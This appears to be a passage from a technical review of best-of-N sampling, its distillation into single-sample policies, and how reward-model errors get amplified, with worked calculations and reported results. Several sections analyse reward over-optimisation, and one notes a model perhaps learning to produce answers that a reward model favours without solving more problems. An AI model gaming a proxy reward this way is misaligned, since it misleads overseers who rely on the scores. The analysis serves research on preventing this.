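The optimal policy here is the tilt. With rewards between 0 and R_max, its density ratio is at most exp(R_max/β), so the bound amounts to the largest density ratio. This is also the average number of draws that exact rejection sampling needs for one response. In the worst case, training therefore needs at least about as much computation as exact sampling from the tilt, but does it during training instead of at every query (own derivation).

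More informative feedback does not remove the requirement. A standard online version of direct preference optimisation explores passively, by generating responses from its current policy and learning from them. The same lower bound applies to the number of reward queries it needs. The XPO algorithm adds a bonus that encourages unfamiliar responses. The number of reward queries it needs grows with the square of the number of features and does not depend on coverage. However, nobody knows whether its training objective can be optimised efficiently, even for this simple class of policies.

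Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm needs little feedback and runs in polynomial time when coverage is good. It uses extra samples from the reference model to narrow the search during training. They also prove that an algorithm cannot achieve comparable guarantees in polynomial time if it changes only the training objective and must explore with policies from the class it is learning. Drawing many samples at once is therefore useful during training as well as after it.

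*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for algorithms that receive a reward only for the final outcome. In the worst case, these algorithms may need a number of reward queries that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This holds even if the queries go to a learned reward model, so collecting more human feedback would not prevent this growth.

A few prompts with poor coverage can account for most of the computation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) measures coverage by the average density ratio. It proves that reaching the optimal reward on every prompt requires a ratio equal to the average of 1/p, where p is the reference model's probability of giving an optimal response. If p is 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, the reference model's first response is optimal about 25% of the time, but the average of 1/p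 is 501 (own calculation).

Training often does much better than the worst case because rewards give partial credit. If the reference model gets each step of a ten-step proof right 10% of the time, it produces a complete proof about once in ten billion attempts. Neither training nor best-of-N has a realistic chance of success if only a complete proof earns a reward. But if each correct step earns some reward, training can first make the early steps more reliable and then improve the later ones by sampling from the updated policy. Best-of-N keeps sampling from the reference model, so it starts with the same low probability of a complete proof on every query.

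Searching step by step helps for the same reason. If a checker could recognise each correct step, about 10 attempts per step would be enough, or 100 in total (own calculation). Foster and colleagues prove a version of this result. They show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores at intermediate points needs good coverage of individual tokens instead of whole responses.

Experiments on how far training goes beyond the reference model often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. This equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect selector. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly makes correct answers that the base model can already produce more likely. Trained models beat their base models when k is small, but the base models often catch up when k is large.

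The pattern does not appear in every model. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered pass@256 from 0.512 to 0.483. With 4 billion parameters, the trained model scored slightly higher than the base model, 0.642 compared with 0.633. But 21.6% of the larger base model's samples ran past the length limit, compared with 1.2% after training. Some of the base model's failures may therefore be unfinished answers, which a longer limit could fix without training.

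## Can training reproduce best-of-N in a single sample?

Best-of-N distillation trains a model so that its single response follows the same distribution as the best of N responses from the reference policy. The extra sampling then happens during training instead of at every query. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses distillation for a live voice assistant, which has to start speaking before the model finishes writing.

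A model that copied best-of-N perfectly would have the same KL divergence and win rate, and would make no response more than N times as likely as the reference policy does. An approximate copy may exceed that limit, even if it matches best-of-N closely on average.

### What each method minimises

The simplest method is supervised training on the winners. The developer draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the best one and trains the model to make it more likely. This minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the responses of best-of-N (written π_N):

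KL(π_N ‖ π) = constant − E_π_N[log π(y)]

When a model is trained only on the best of each N responses, the best-of-N distribution is exactly what minimizes the loss with unlimited data. In practice, Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the reference model. Because the method discards the N − 1 losing responses, the training data doesn't show which features of the winner made it win, and training also reinforces the winner's incidental wording.

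Gui and colleagues' own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the N responses. For best-of-N, the log density ratio of a response at reward quantile u is log N + (N−1) · log u. The gap between the ratios of the best and worst responses is therefore (N−1) · (log u_best − log u_worst). Over N uniform draws, log u averages −1/N for the highest and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the lowest, so the average gap is

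T = (N−1) · [1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)]

BoNBoN penalises the squared difference between the model's gap and a target T, which is 1 for N = 2 and 18.15 for N = 8. Because N determines T, the developer has no KL weight to tune.

This loss controls only the gap, so a model can satisfy it by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. They therefore add the supervised loss on the winners, weighted so that the two losses contribute about equally.

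Best-of-N doesn't quite minimise the squared loss, although they state that it minimises both parts. The gap equals T only on average. Under an exact best-of-8 policy, its standard deviation is 8.6 nats, and the loss penalises that spread, so a policy with slightly smaller gaps has a lower loss. Among policies whose density ratio is a power of u, the loss is lowest at the equivalent of best-of-6.7. For N = 2, the exact minimiser is the exponential tilt with 2u as the reward and β = 1, which has a win rate of 65.7% instead of 66.7% (own calculations). The error is small in these cases, and the supervised part pulls the policy back towards best-of-N.

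Variational best-of-N, from Amini and colleagues, minimises the backward divergence KL(π ‖ π_N), which averages over the responses of the policy in training. Substituting the continuous formula for π_N turns this into maximising

(N−1) · E_π[log u] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is ordinary RLHF with the log quantile as its reward, so Amini and colleagues can optimise it with PPO. N is only a setting here, so raising it requires no extra samples. But estimating u requires scoring a set of reference responses to every training prompt in advance.

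To see how many samples they needed, Amini and colleagues compared smaller sets with sets of 600 on 5,000 prompts. A statistical test showed a difference on 6.1% of prompts with 5 samples and on none with 250. The test gives less assurance about very bad responses, because a response that scores below every reference sample has an estimated quantile of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. In their summarisation experiment, the team fitted a smooth curve to the estimates.

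Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, minimises the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted sum of the forward and backward divergences. The two penalise different mistakes. Suppose a model returns a best-of-8 response 95% of the time and an ordinary reference response the other 5%. The forward divergence is only 0.02 nats, because the model still produces everything that best-of-8 produces. The backward divergence is 0.15 nats, because best-of-8 would almost never return some of the ordinary responses (own calculations). A model that always gave the same excellent answer would have a high forward divergence, because it leaves out good alternatives.

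### Repeating a small best-of-N

Best-of-N is hard to imitate directly when N is large. Supervised training needs N samples for each winner, and methods that use quantiles become sensitive to errors in estimating them. If an estimate places a response at the 90th percentile instead of the 95th, the best-of-64 target for that response is too low by a factor of 30. For best-of-2, the error is about 5% (own calculations).

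Sessa and colleagues avoid this by distilling a small best-of-N repeatedly. A draw from the reference policy has a quantile below u with probability u. For a perfect copy of best-of-N, the probability is u^N. Best-of-N applied to the copy returns a response below u only if all N of its draws are below u, which has probability

(u^N)^N = u^(N²)

Applying best-of-N to a model already trained to match best-of-N gives best-of-N² on the original model. After k rounds, the result is u^(N^k), or best-of-N^k. With N = 4 and k = 5, this is best-of-1,024, although each round draws only four samples per training prompt, or 20 in total. Four samples are enough in the fifth round because each one is already as good as the best of 256 reference responses.

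Four samples give little information about the distribution for any one prompt, so the method relies on the network combining what it learns from many prompts. The table shows how two kinds of error change the result (own calculations).

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Perfect copies | KL of perfect copies (nats) | Each copy reaches only best-of-3.5 | Quantiles never updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 3.5 | 4 |
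| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | 43 | 10 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 4.55 | 150 | 13 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 525 | 16 |

In the fourth column, a shortfall of one-eighth per round leaves the final policy with about half the intended N. The effect is small, since halving N at this scale reduces the KL divergence from the starting policy by only about 0.7 nats.

The last column shows why the developer has to measure quantiles again each round. A response at the 80th percentile of the reference policy is only at the 41st percentile of a best-of-4 copy, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41. If training keeps rewarding log u with the original quantiles, each round multiplies the density by u³, so five rounds give a density proportional to u¹⁵, which is only best-of-16. Variational best-of-N can score its reference samples once and reuse them, but repeated distillation needs new samples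 as the policy improves.

A second round of selection can partly correct some copying errors. Suppose the first copy still returns an ordinary reference response 5% of the time, which gives it a win rate of 78.5%, compared with 80% for exact best-of-4. If the second round is perfect, the win rate rises to 93.9%, compared with 94.1% for exact best-of-16, because selection removes most of the leftover bad responses (own calculations). Selection cannot restore good responses that a copy has stopped producing. Training with a backward divergence alone makes this loss more likely, since it doesn't directly penalise leaving responses out.

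The practical version, J-BOND, replaces separate rounds with a continuously moving anchor, which starts as the reference policy. At each step, the algorithm draws two responses from the anchor and one from the policy in training. It trains the policy to imitate the better anchor response, which reduces the forward divergence. To reduce the backward divergence, it gives the policy's response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which matches the log quantile. At the 10th percentile, the average reward is −2.25, close to the log quantile of −2.30 (own calculation). After each update, the anchor's weights move a small fraction, such as 2%, of the way towards the policy's.

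Repeated distillation alone has no natural stopping point. *Faster WIND* (2024) supplies one by recasting the process as a game between two policies, each optimized to beat the other with a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference. The game has a unique equilibrium when the penalty is positive. However, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of distillation only makes the model as good as best-of-N, and that reaching the equilibrium takes repeated rounds until convergence.

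### How well the copies work

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The reference policy was a fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the dialogues, they used about 107,000 training examples with responses under 500 characters. The baselines were supervised training on the winning responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and IPO, a related method with a squared loss on response pairs. They ran DPO and IPO on the original pairs and, separately, on the best and worst of eight new responses.

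BoNBoN had the best trade-off between win rate and response length. With N = 8, it won about 85% of comparisons with the reference, while DPO and IPO models with similar win rates changed the responses much more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. Exact best-of-8 would win 88.9%, and an 85% win rate corresponds to an N of about 5.7 (own calculation). Training on newly sampled responses worked much better than training on the original pairs, which suggests that some of the gain came from the data rather than the loss.

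The same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results, so the experiment measures how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-N under a known reward. It does not show that people would prefer its responses.

Amini and colleagues got weaker results from BoNBoN when they used GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. They trained models at many settings and checked which were on the frontier, meaning no other trained model did better on both the score and the KL divergence.

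| Method | Share of frontier points, win rate against KL | Share of frontier points, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares depend partly on how many settings the team tried for each method and where those settings fell on the KL axis. Best-of-N itself, plotted from its formulas, did better than all four methods.

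They then fine-tuned Pythia on summaries with N = 100 and scored the results with a larger reward model. Best-of-N again did best. Variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, which shift probability towards the most likely words, but the two were similar at 0.75 and 1. Training optimises the policy as sampled at temperature 1, so this is weak evidence that the new objective improved that policy. The objective may instead have concentrated probability in a way that helps at low temperatures.

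Sessa and colleagues first tested BOND on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They used a T5 model and a reward based on whether the article supports the summary. With N = 8, giving the forward and backward divergences equal weight kept both low. It also raised the log quantile about as much as the backward divergence alone did, and more than the forward divergence alone. In a second test, ordinary BOND with N = 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving during training, sooner for smaller N. Repeated BOND with N = 2 or 4 kept improving as its KL grew, but at a given KL its log quantile was essentially the same as ordinary BOND's.

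On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, J-BOND achieved a better reward–KL trade-off than four runs of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The moving anchor contributed to this, since replacing it with one that jumped to the current policy every 50 steps gave the same reward at a noticeably higher KL divergence. Google also used J-BOND for its Gemma 1.1 models, though a released model's performance depends on much more than the algorithm used in this stage of training.

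Each of these papers finds its own method ahead, so tests by other teams are valuable. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reran BoNBoN and BOND as baselines on Google's PaLM-2 S, though it too was promoting a new method. That method runs PPO with the reward quantile, estimated from 100 reference responses per prompt. It had a better trade-off between win rate and KL than both baselines on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and about the same trade-off on summaries. The result suggests that measuring quantiles accurately may matter as much as choosing a divergence.

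*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds how far one response from a trained policy can fall short of best-of-K, with the K responses drawn from the policy that generated the training data. The bound grows with the training loss and with the KL weight β, so it is weak when β is large, even if the training loss is low.

Recent results from control tasks are less encouraging. *FASTER* (2026) reports that training a policy to imitate the best of N actions did substantially worse than the paper's own selection method, and attributes this to a scoring function that kept changing during training. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compared best-of-N with a one-step policy trained to raise the same scores. On Square, a robot manipulation task, the policy eventually matched best-of-N's 96% success rate but took longer. On Tool Hang, the policy failed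 at every setting tried, while best-of-N succeeded 91% of the time. On a puzzle task, the policy peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-N reached 40%. Language models usually train against a fixed reward model, which avoids the problem of changing scores. *Generative Value Classifier* trained its policy to raise the scores directly rather than to imitate the best samples, so its results are only indirect evidence about distillation.

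### Training a model that will use best-of-N later

Developers can also keep best-of-N and train the model to work well with it. If a model perfectly copies best-of-16, applying best-of-4 to its outputs behaves like best-of-64 (4 × 16) on the original model, but requires only four samples per query. However, copying best-of-16 is not the most efficient way to train if the developer knows that best-of-4 will follow.

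The ordinary KL-regularised optimum maximises the average reward of one response, whereas best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring of N responses. Suppose one model solves half of all problems every time and never solves the rest, while another has an independent 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 50% and the second 40%. With four attempts and a perfect selector, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 87% (own calculation).

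Balashankar and colleagues work out what to reward instead. Let F(u) be the share of the trained policy's responses with a reference quantile of at most u. The best of N responses from the trained policy beats the best of N from the reference with probability

1 − N · ∫ F(v)^N · v^(N−1) dv, with v from 0 to 1

Giving slightly more probability to responses at quantile u changes F only above u. Differentiating gives the value of a response at that quantile:

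Φ(u) = −N² · ∫ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv, with v from u to 1

The best policy under a KL penalty is the exponential tilt with Φ as its reward. Φ depends on F, and F depends on the policy, so Balashankar and colleagues solve for both by updating each in turn.

When the policy is still close to the reference, F(v) is approximately v, and Φ is a constant plus a multiple of u^(2N−1). For N = 4 the reward is u⁷, and less than 1% of its total range lies below the median. The log quantile instead changes most among bad responses, strongly penalising those that best-of-4 would discard anyway. The table shows how much of the largest possible gain in win rate each reward achieves when the KL divergence is small (own calculations).

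| Reward used in training | Judged on one response | Judged on best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| log u (imitates best-of-N) | 87% | 48% |
| u (optimal for one response) | 100% | 75% |
| exp(10u) | 69% | 99% |
| u⁷ | 75% | 100% |

Balashankar and colleagues also found exp(10u) almost as good as the exact solution for N = 4, and used it to train PaLM-2 S. When they then applied best-of-4, the model's win rate, as judged by a larger model, was up to 3% higher than the best baseline's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. As their theory predicted, exp(5u) worked better for N = 2. To defend against attackers who sample repeatedly until a model gives a harmful answer, they used a reward of −exp(−10u), which concentrates on the worst responses. This improved the win rate in that setting by up to 5%.

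The KL penalty here applies only to the trained model. The answers users see are further from the reference model, because best-of-N selects among the trained model's responses. If the penalty applied to the final answers instead, their ideal distribution would be the same as before, and training would only need to produce a policy that yields this distribution after best-of-N selection (own derivation).

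With pass/fail rewards, training for best-of-N mainly puts more weight on hard problems, whereas ordinary RL gives equal weight to the same increase in single-attempt success rate on any problem. If a model fails a problem with probability p, best-of-N with a perfect selector succeeds with probability 1 − p^N. A small increase in the single-attempt success rate therefore raises the best-of-N success rate by N · p^(N−1) times that amount. With N = 32, the factor is 23 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and almost zero for one it solves half the time (own calculation).

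Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues built this weighting into training for Gemma 2B in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024). On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 samples rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, whereas ordinary RL lowered it to 59.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share with a correct answer among 32 rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) extends the approach to rewards with more than two values. The method draws a larger batch, considers every group of k responses, and credits each response with the highest reward in each group it belongs to. A batch of eight contains 70 groups of four, so each sample contributes to many estimates.

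The gains depended on training with the same selector that would later choose the answers. When a learned reward model picked the best of 32 responses on MATH, training with that reward model raised accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. Accuracy from a single response also rose, from 22% to 26%. Models that Chow and colleagues trained against the true answers improved much less when the reward model chose the response. Training with the reward model did not significantly raise the share of problems with at least one correct response. The model may have learned to produce correct answers that the reward model would choose, without solving many more problems.

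## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

Best-of-N and the exponential tilt amplify errors in the proxy reward differently. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score, and all the others share a lower one. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens 1.6% of the time at N = 16 and 63% of the time at N = 1,000. The size of the error doesn't affect these rates, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. With β = 1, the tilt returns the bad response 13% of the time if its score is 5 units above the rest, and 96% of the time if the gap is 10 units (own calculations).

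With a fixed KL limit instead of a fixed β, the size of the error no longer matters in this example, but the error still affects the tilt. At 1.84 nats, the usual formula's value for best-of-16, the tilt returns the bad response 36% of the time (own calculation).

Selection can only do harm here, because the other responses are all equally good. More often, it helps until the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. Suppose a response's true reward equals its quantile under the reward model, except that the top-scoring 0.1% of responses have a true reward of zero. The average true reward under best-of-N is then N/(N+1) · 0.999^(N+1) (own calculations).

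| N | Average proxy quantile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| 31 | 0.969 | 0.938 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.895 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.367 |

The true reward peaks at N = 31, roughly one over the square root of the share of overscored responses. By N = 1,000, best-of-N does worse than the reference policy, even though the proxy reward is still rising.

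### Squared error and average reward

Huang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a single prompt, with rewards between 0 and R_max. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over reference responses. Regret is how far a policy's average true reward falls below that of a comparison policy π*. They measure coverage by C, the average density ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) over responses from π*, so a large C means poor coverage.

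The reason for combining these two quantities is a short inequality. Let w be the density ratio of any policy π. The average size of the error on that policy's responses is E_π₀[w · |error|], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|error|] ≤ √(E_π₀[w²]) · ε

E_π₀[w²] is the density ratio averaged over the policy's own responses. In the opening example, a policy that always returned the bad response would have an average ratio of 1,000. The right-hand side would then equal the full error on that response, so the inequality would hold with equality (own calculation).

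Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this cost in general. For any way of choosing among reference samples, and any C of at least 16, some problem produces a regret of at least ¼ · √C · ε, however many samples the method draws. For best-of-N, they prove that once N is large enough relative to C,

regret ≲ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √N · ε

The symbol ≲ means the inequality omits a constant factor. The part that falls with N is the loss from not finding good enough responses. The comparison policy can put at most C/N of its probability on responses that it makes more than N times as likely, and best-of-N cannot match it on those. The part that rises with N is the loss from the reward model's errors. When scores are continuous, best-of-N's average density ratio is N²/(2N−1), so the average error on its responses is at most 2.9ε at N = 16 and 22ε at N = 1,000 (own calculations).

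Balancing the two parts gives an N proportional to (1/ε)^(2/3) and a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The lower limit on regret for all methods is proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 therefore improves best-of-N's guarantee by a factor of 100, while the best possible guarantee improves by a factor of 1,000 (own calculation).

Huang and colleagues also show that a better proof could not remove this weakness of best-of-N. For every N, they construct a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N's regret is at least on the order of ε^(2/3). The problem can depend on N, so the theorem shows that choosing N from coverage and average error alone cannot guarantee regret of a lower order. A developer who can measure the true reward at several values of N might still do better.

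The weakness disappears if the comparison policy's largest density ratio is close to its average, as it is in pass/fail tasks. If 10% of reference responses are correct, the policy that returns only correct responses can make each of them 10 times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 10. Best-of-N with a suitable N then comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

### Penalising large density ratios

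Huang and colleagues' alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence. It aims for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − (β/2) · E_π₀[(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²]

where r is the proxy reward. The average on the right is the χ² divergence, which equals the policy's average density ratio minus 1. The penalty therefore falls on the same quantity that multiplies ε in the error inequality. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

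π(y)/π₀(y) = max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this policy, the density ratio rises linearly with the score, whereas under the tilt it rises exponentially. With β = 1, this policy returns the bad response in the opening example 0.6% of the time if the gap is 5 units and 1.1% if it is 10. Using the same β for both policies is a fair comparison for small movements from the reference policy, where half the χ² divergence is close to the KL divergence. But the method treats errors and real improvements alike. If the response with the 10-unit lead were excellent, the policy would still return it only 1.1% of the time (own calculations).

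To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws N responses and finds the λ for which the formula averages 1 over them. It then draws new responses and accepts each with probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest possible ratio, (R_max − λ)/β. If it rejects all N, it returns one extra draw.

In the "Why is the sky blue?" example with β = 1, λ is 0, so each response's density ratio equals its reward. The sampler never accepts A, accepts B a third of the time and C two-thirds, and always accepts D. It takes three draws on average and returns B, C and D with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% (own calculations). In general, the method needs on the order of R_max/β draws, up to a logarithmic factor, while exact sampling from the tilt can require exp(R_max/β).

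With enough draws, the method's guarantee is

regret ≲ √C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

Choosing β = ε/√C reduces this to √C · ε, which matches the limit for all methods up to a constant factor. N does not appear in the guarantee, so extra draws cannot push performance below it, though they can still reduce performance that was better than the guarantee. In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and how much to trust the scores, whereas this method uses β to set the trust separately. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, which the developer usually does not know.

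Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a multiple-choice exam (MMLU). They generated 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini. Each cell lists the χ² method first, then best-of-8,192.

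| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

The difference is clearest for the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N made the answers worse and the χ² method did not. Many of the other differences are within the margins of error. The comparison also favours the χ² method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but fixed N at 8,192. It therefore shows that the method resists over-optimisation, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Sriraman and Block note that tuned best-of-N mostly did better in these experiments, in either accuracy or the number of samples needed.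 This agrees with the theory, since answers on all three tasks are either right or wrong.

### Pairwise error and win rate

Sriraman and Block object to measuring a reward model by its squared error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not what best-of-N returns. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true reward to compare them with. Sriraman and Block instead use the pairwise error ε_pw, the probability that the proxy and true rewards disagree about which of two reference responses is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. In the opening example, if the bad response is truly worse than the rest, ε_pw is about 0.2%, whatever its proxy score (own calculation).

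They also measure performance by win rate against the reference policy. For coverage they use

E_M = Σ max{0, π*(y) − M · π₀(y)}

This is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. It is zero if no response becomes more than M times as likely. Their guarantee for best-of-N is

win-rate regret ≲ N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw)

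The proof replaces the comparison policy with a version whose density ratio is capped at M, which lowers the win rate by at most E_M. Rejection sampling can imitate the capped policy using N reference draws, with a failure probability of about exp(−N/M). Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of the same draws, so it does at least as well under the proxy. Switching from the proxy to the true reward lowers the win rate by at most N · ε_pw, because best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

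Sriraman and Block then prove that for any method that selects among reference samples, there is a problem with a regret of at least the order of

min over M of {M · ε_pw + E_M}

This matches best-of-N's guarantee except for the logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible in the worst case. When coverage is measured by the average density ratio, E_M is at most C/M, so the limit is roughly √(C · ε_pw). With C = 10 and ε_pw = 0.1%, the best N is about 100, and regret is guaranteed to be at most about 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculations).

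An error of 0.1% is far below what developers see. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models disagreed with about 30% of labelers' choices, partly because the labelers disagreed with each other. At 30%, N · ε_pw exceeds 1 when N = 4, but win-rate regret can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful prediction for such a reward model. It still shows how best-of-N compares with other methods in the worst case. Best-of-N can work in practice because the errors do not all fall on the highest-scoring responses.

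### Drawing from the top quantile

Best-of-N still degrades under these assumptions when N is too large. Sriraman and Block designed their rule of returning a random response from the top 1/M to prevent this. It approximates the policy that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − R_max · E_M(π ‖ π₀)

Moving probability above the cap of M costs R_max per unit, at least as much as any response could gain in reward. The best policy is therefore the threshold policy, which returns only the top-scoring 1/M of responses. With N draws, the rule's guarantee is

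win-rate regret ≲ E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N

The errors are now multiplied by M, which stays fixed, so extra draws do no harm. With M = 10, the method returns the bad response in the opening example at most 1% of the time, even with a million draws. In the example where the top 0.1% of responses have a true reward of zero, the best M is about 22, which gives an average true reward of 0.955 with many draws, compared with at most 0.938 for best-of-N (own calculations).

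The extra draws also bring little benefit. With M = 10 and a perfect reward model, the win rate cannot exceed 95%, only one percentage point above the guarantee for 100 draws. The developer also has to choose M, which is as hard as choosing N. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method when degradation at large N is not a concern.

Both guarantees extend to win rates against another model, such as a stronger chatbot. The error term grows by a factor of L, the largest density ratio between that model and the reference, which could be enormous if the other model is much stronger.

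### Why the two results are compatible

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate |
| Error in the reward model | Mean squared error | Disagreement on pairs |
| Coverage | Average density ratio | Probability above M times the reference |
| Best-of-N with a tuned N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Method that does not degrade | χ² penalty | Random choice from the top 1/M |

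Either the squared error or the pairwise error can be large while the other is small. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant can make the squared error arbitrarily large while leaving the pairwise error at zero. Sriraman and Block show the reverse with many responses of nearly equal quality. Suppose 10% of responses are worth 10, the rest are worth between 0 and 0.005, and the reward model adds a random error of plus or minus 0.01. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the proxy and true rewards order at least 20% of pairs differently (own calculation from their construction).

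The goals differ too. Huang and colleagues' difficult problems depend on rare responses with large rewards, which change the average reward but hardly affect the win rate. If the bad response in the opening example is 1 unit worse than the others, best-of-16 lowers the average true reward by 0.015 units relative to the reference policy. If the response is 1,000 units worse, best-of-16 lowers the average by 15 units. The win rate falls from 50% to 49.3% in both cases (own calculations).

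Win rate is a reasonable goal when all mistakes are about equally bad, as with slightly unhelpful answers, but a poor one when a few mistakes could be very harmful. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average reward. They also show that the χ² method's win-rate regret can exceed the top-quantile rule's by any factor, even with the best β.

The papers' results agree on pass/fail tasks if the reward model also outputs only pass or fail. The win rate is then a rescaled pass rate, and the pairwise error is at most the mean squared error (my derivation). Tuned best-of-N is close to optimal by both standards.

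### Why a KL penalty can fail

Because the tilt's weights are exponential, even one very rare error can be decisive. Suppose that 10% of reference responses are good and score 1, while one in a million is bad but scores 20. The rest score 0, and only the good responses have any value. The tilt then returns a good response at most about 15% of the time, whatever the value of β, because any β small enough to strongly favour good responses favours bad ones far more. With the χ² penalty and β = 0.1, the policy returns a good response over 99.9% of the time, and so does best-of-100 (own calculations).

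This result holds for the ideal policy but may not hold for an actual training run, which might never generate the bad response. Training is much more likely to encounter errors that affect a common style of response.

Heavy-tailed errors make the problem worse, as Kwa and colleagues showed. Giving a small probability to responses with enormous errors can greatly raise the proxy reward. The KL divergence depends on that probability multiplied by the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can stay small even when the ratio is huge.

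Zhang and colleagues describe the tail of the reward distribution with a parameter θ, where the probability of a reward above t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). The normal distribution has θ = 2, the exponential has θ = 1, and values below 1 mean heavy tails. The example here uses θ = ½ and two policies that occasionally return an extreme response and otherwise copy the reference (own calculations).

| Extreme response | How often | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Order-2 Rényi divergence (nats) |
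|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 10,000 | 1% | at least 100 | 0.94 | 91 |
| Reward above 1,000,000 | 0.1% | at least 1,000 | 0.99 | 986 |

Continuing in this way raises the proxy reward without limit while the KL divergence stays below 1 nat. Lowering the KL limit does not prevent this, because the policy can return the extreme responses less often and choose more extreme ones.

The Rényi divergence of order 2 exposes these policies because it is the logarithm of the average density ratio, which equals 1 plus the χ² divergence. A limit on it therefore restricts the gain in reward even with heavy tails. For rewards with mean m and standard deviation σ under the reference policy, and any policy with density ratio w,

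E_π[r] − m = E_π₀[(w − 1)(r − m)] ≤ σ · √χ²

The inequality again follows from Cauchy–Schwarz and requires only finite variance (own derivation), while the KL ceiling, σ · √(2 KL), requires tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

Zhang and colleagues prove more general bounds of this kind, which adapt to θ. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on individual tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to a gold reward model than a KL penalty did. Zhang and colleagues also show that the proxy reward of best-of-N is at most a multiple of (log N)^(1/θ), so heavy tails make best-of-N more vulnerable too, but N still limits the damage. For θ = ½, this bound grows by a factor of 6.2 between N = 16 and N = 1,000, compared with 1.6 for normal tails (own calculation).

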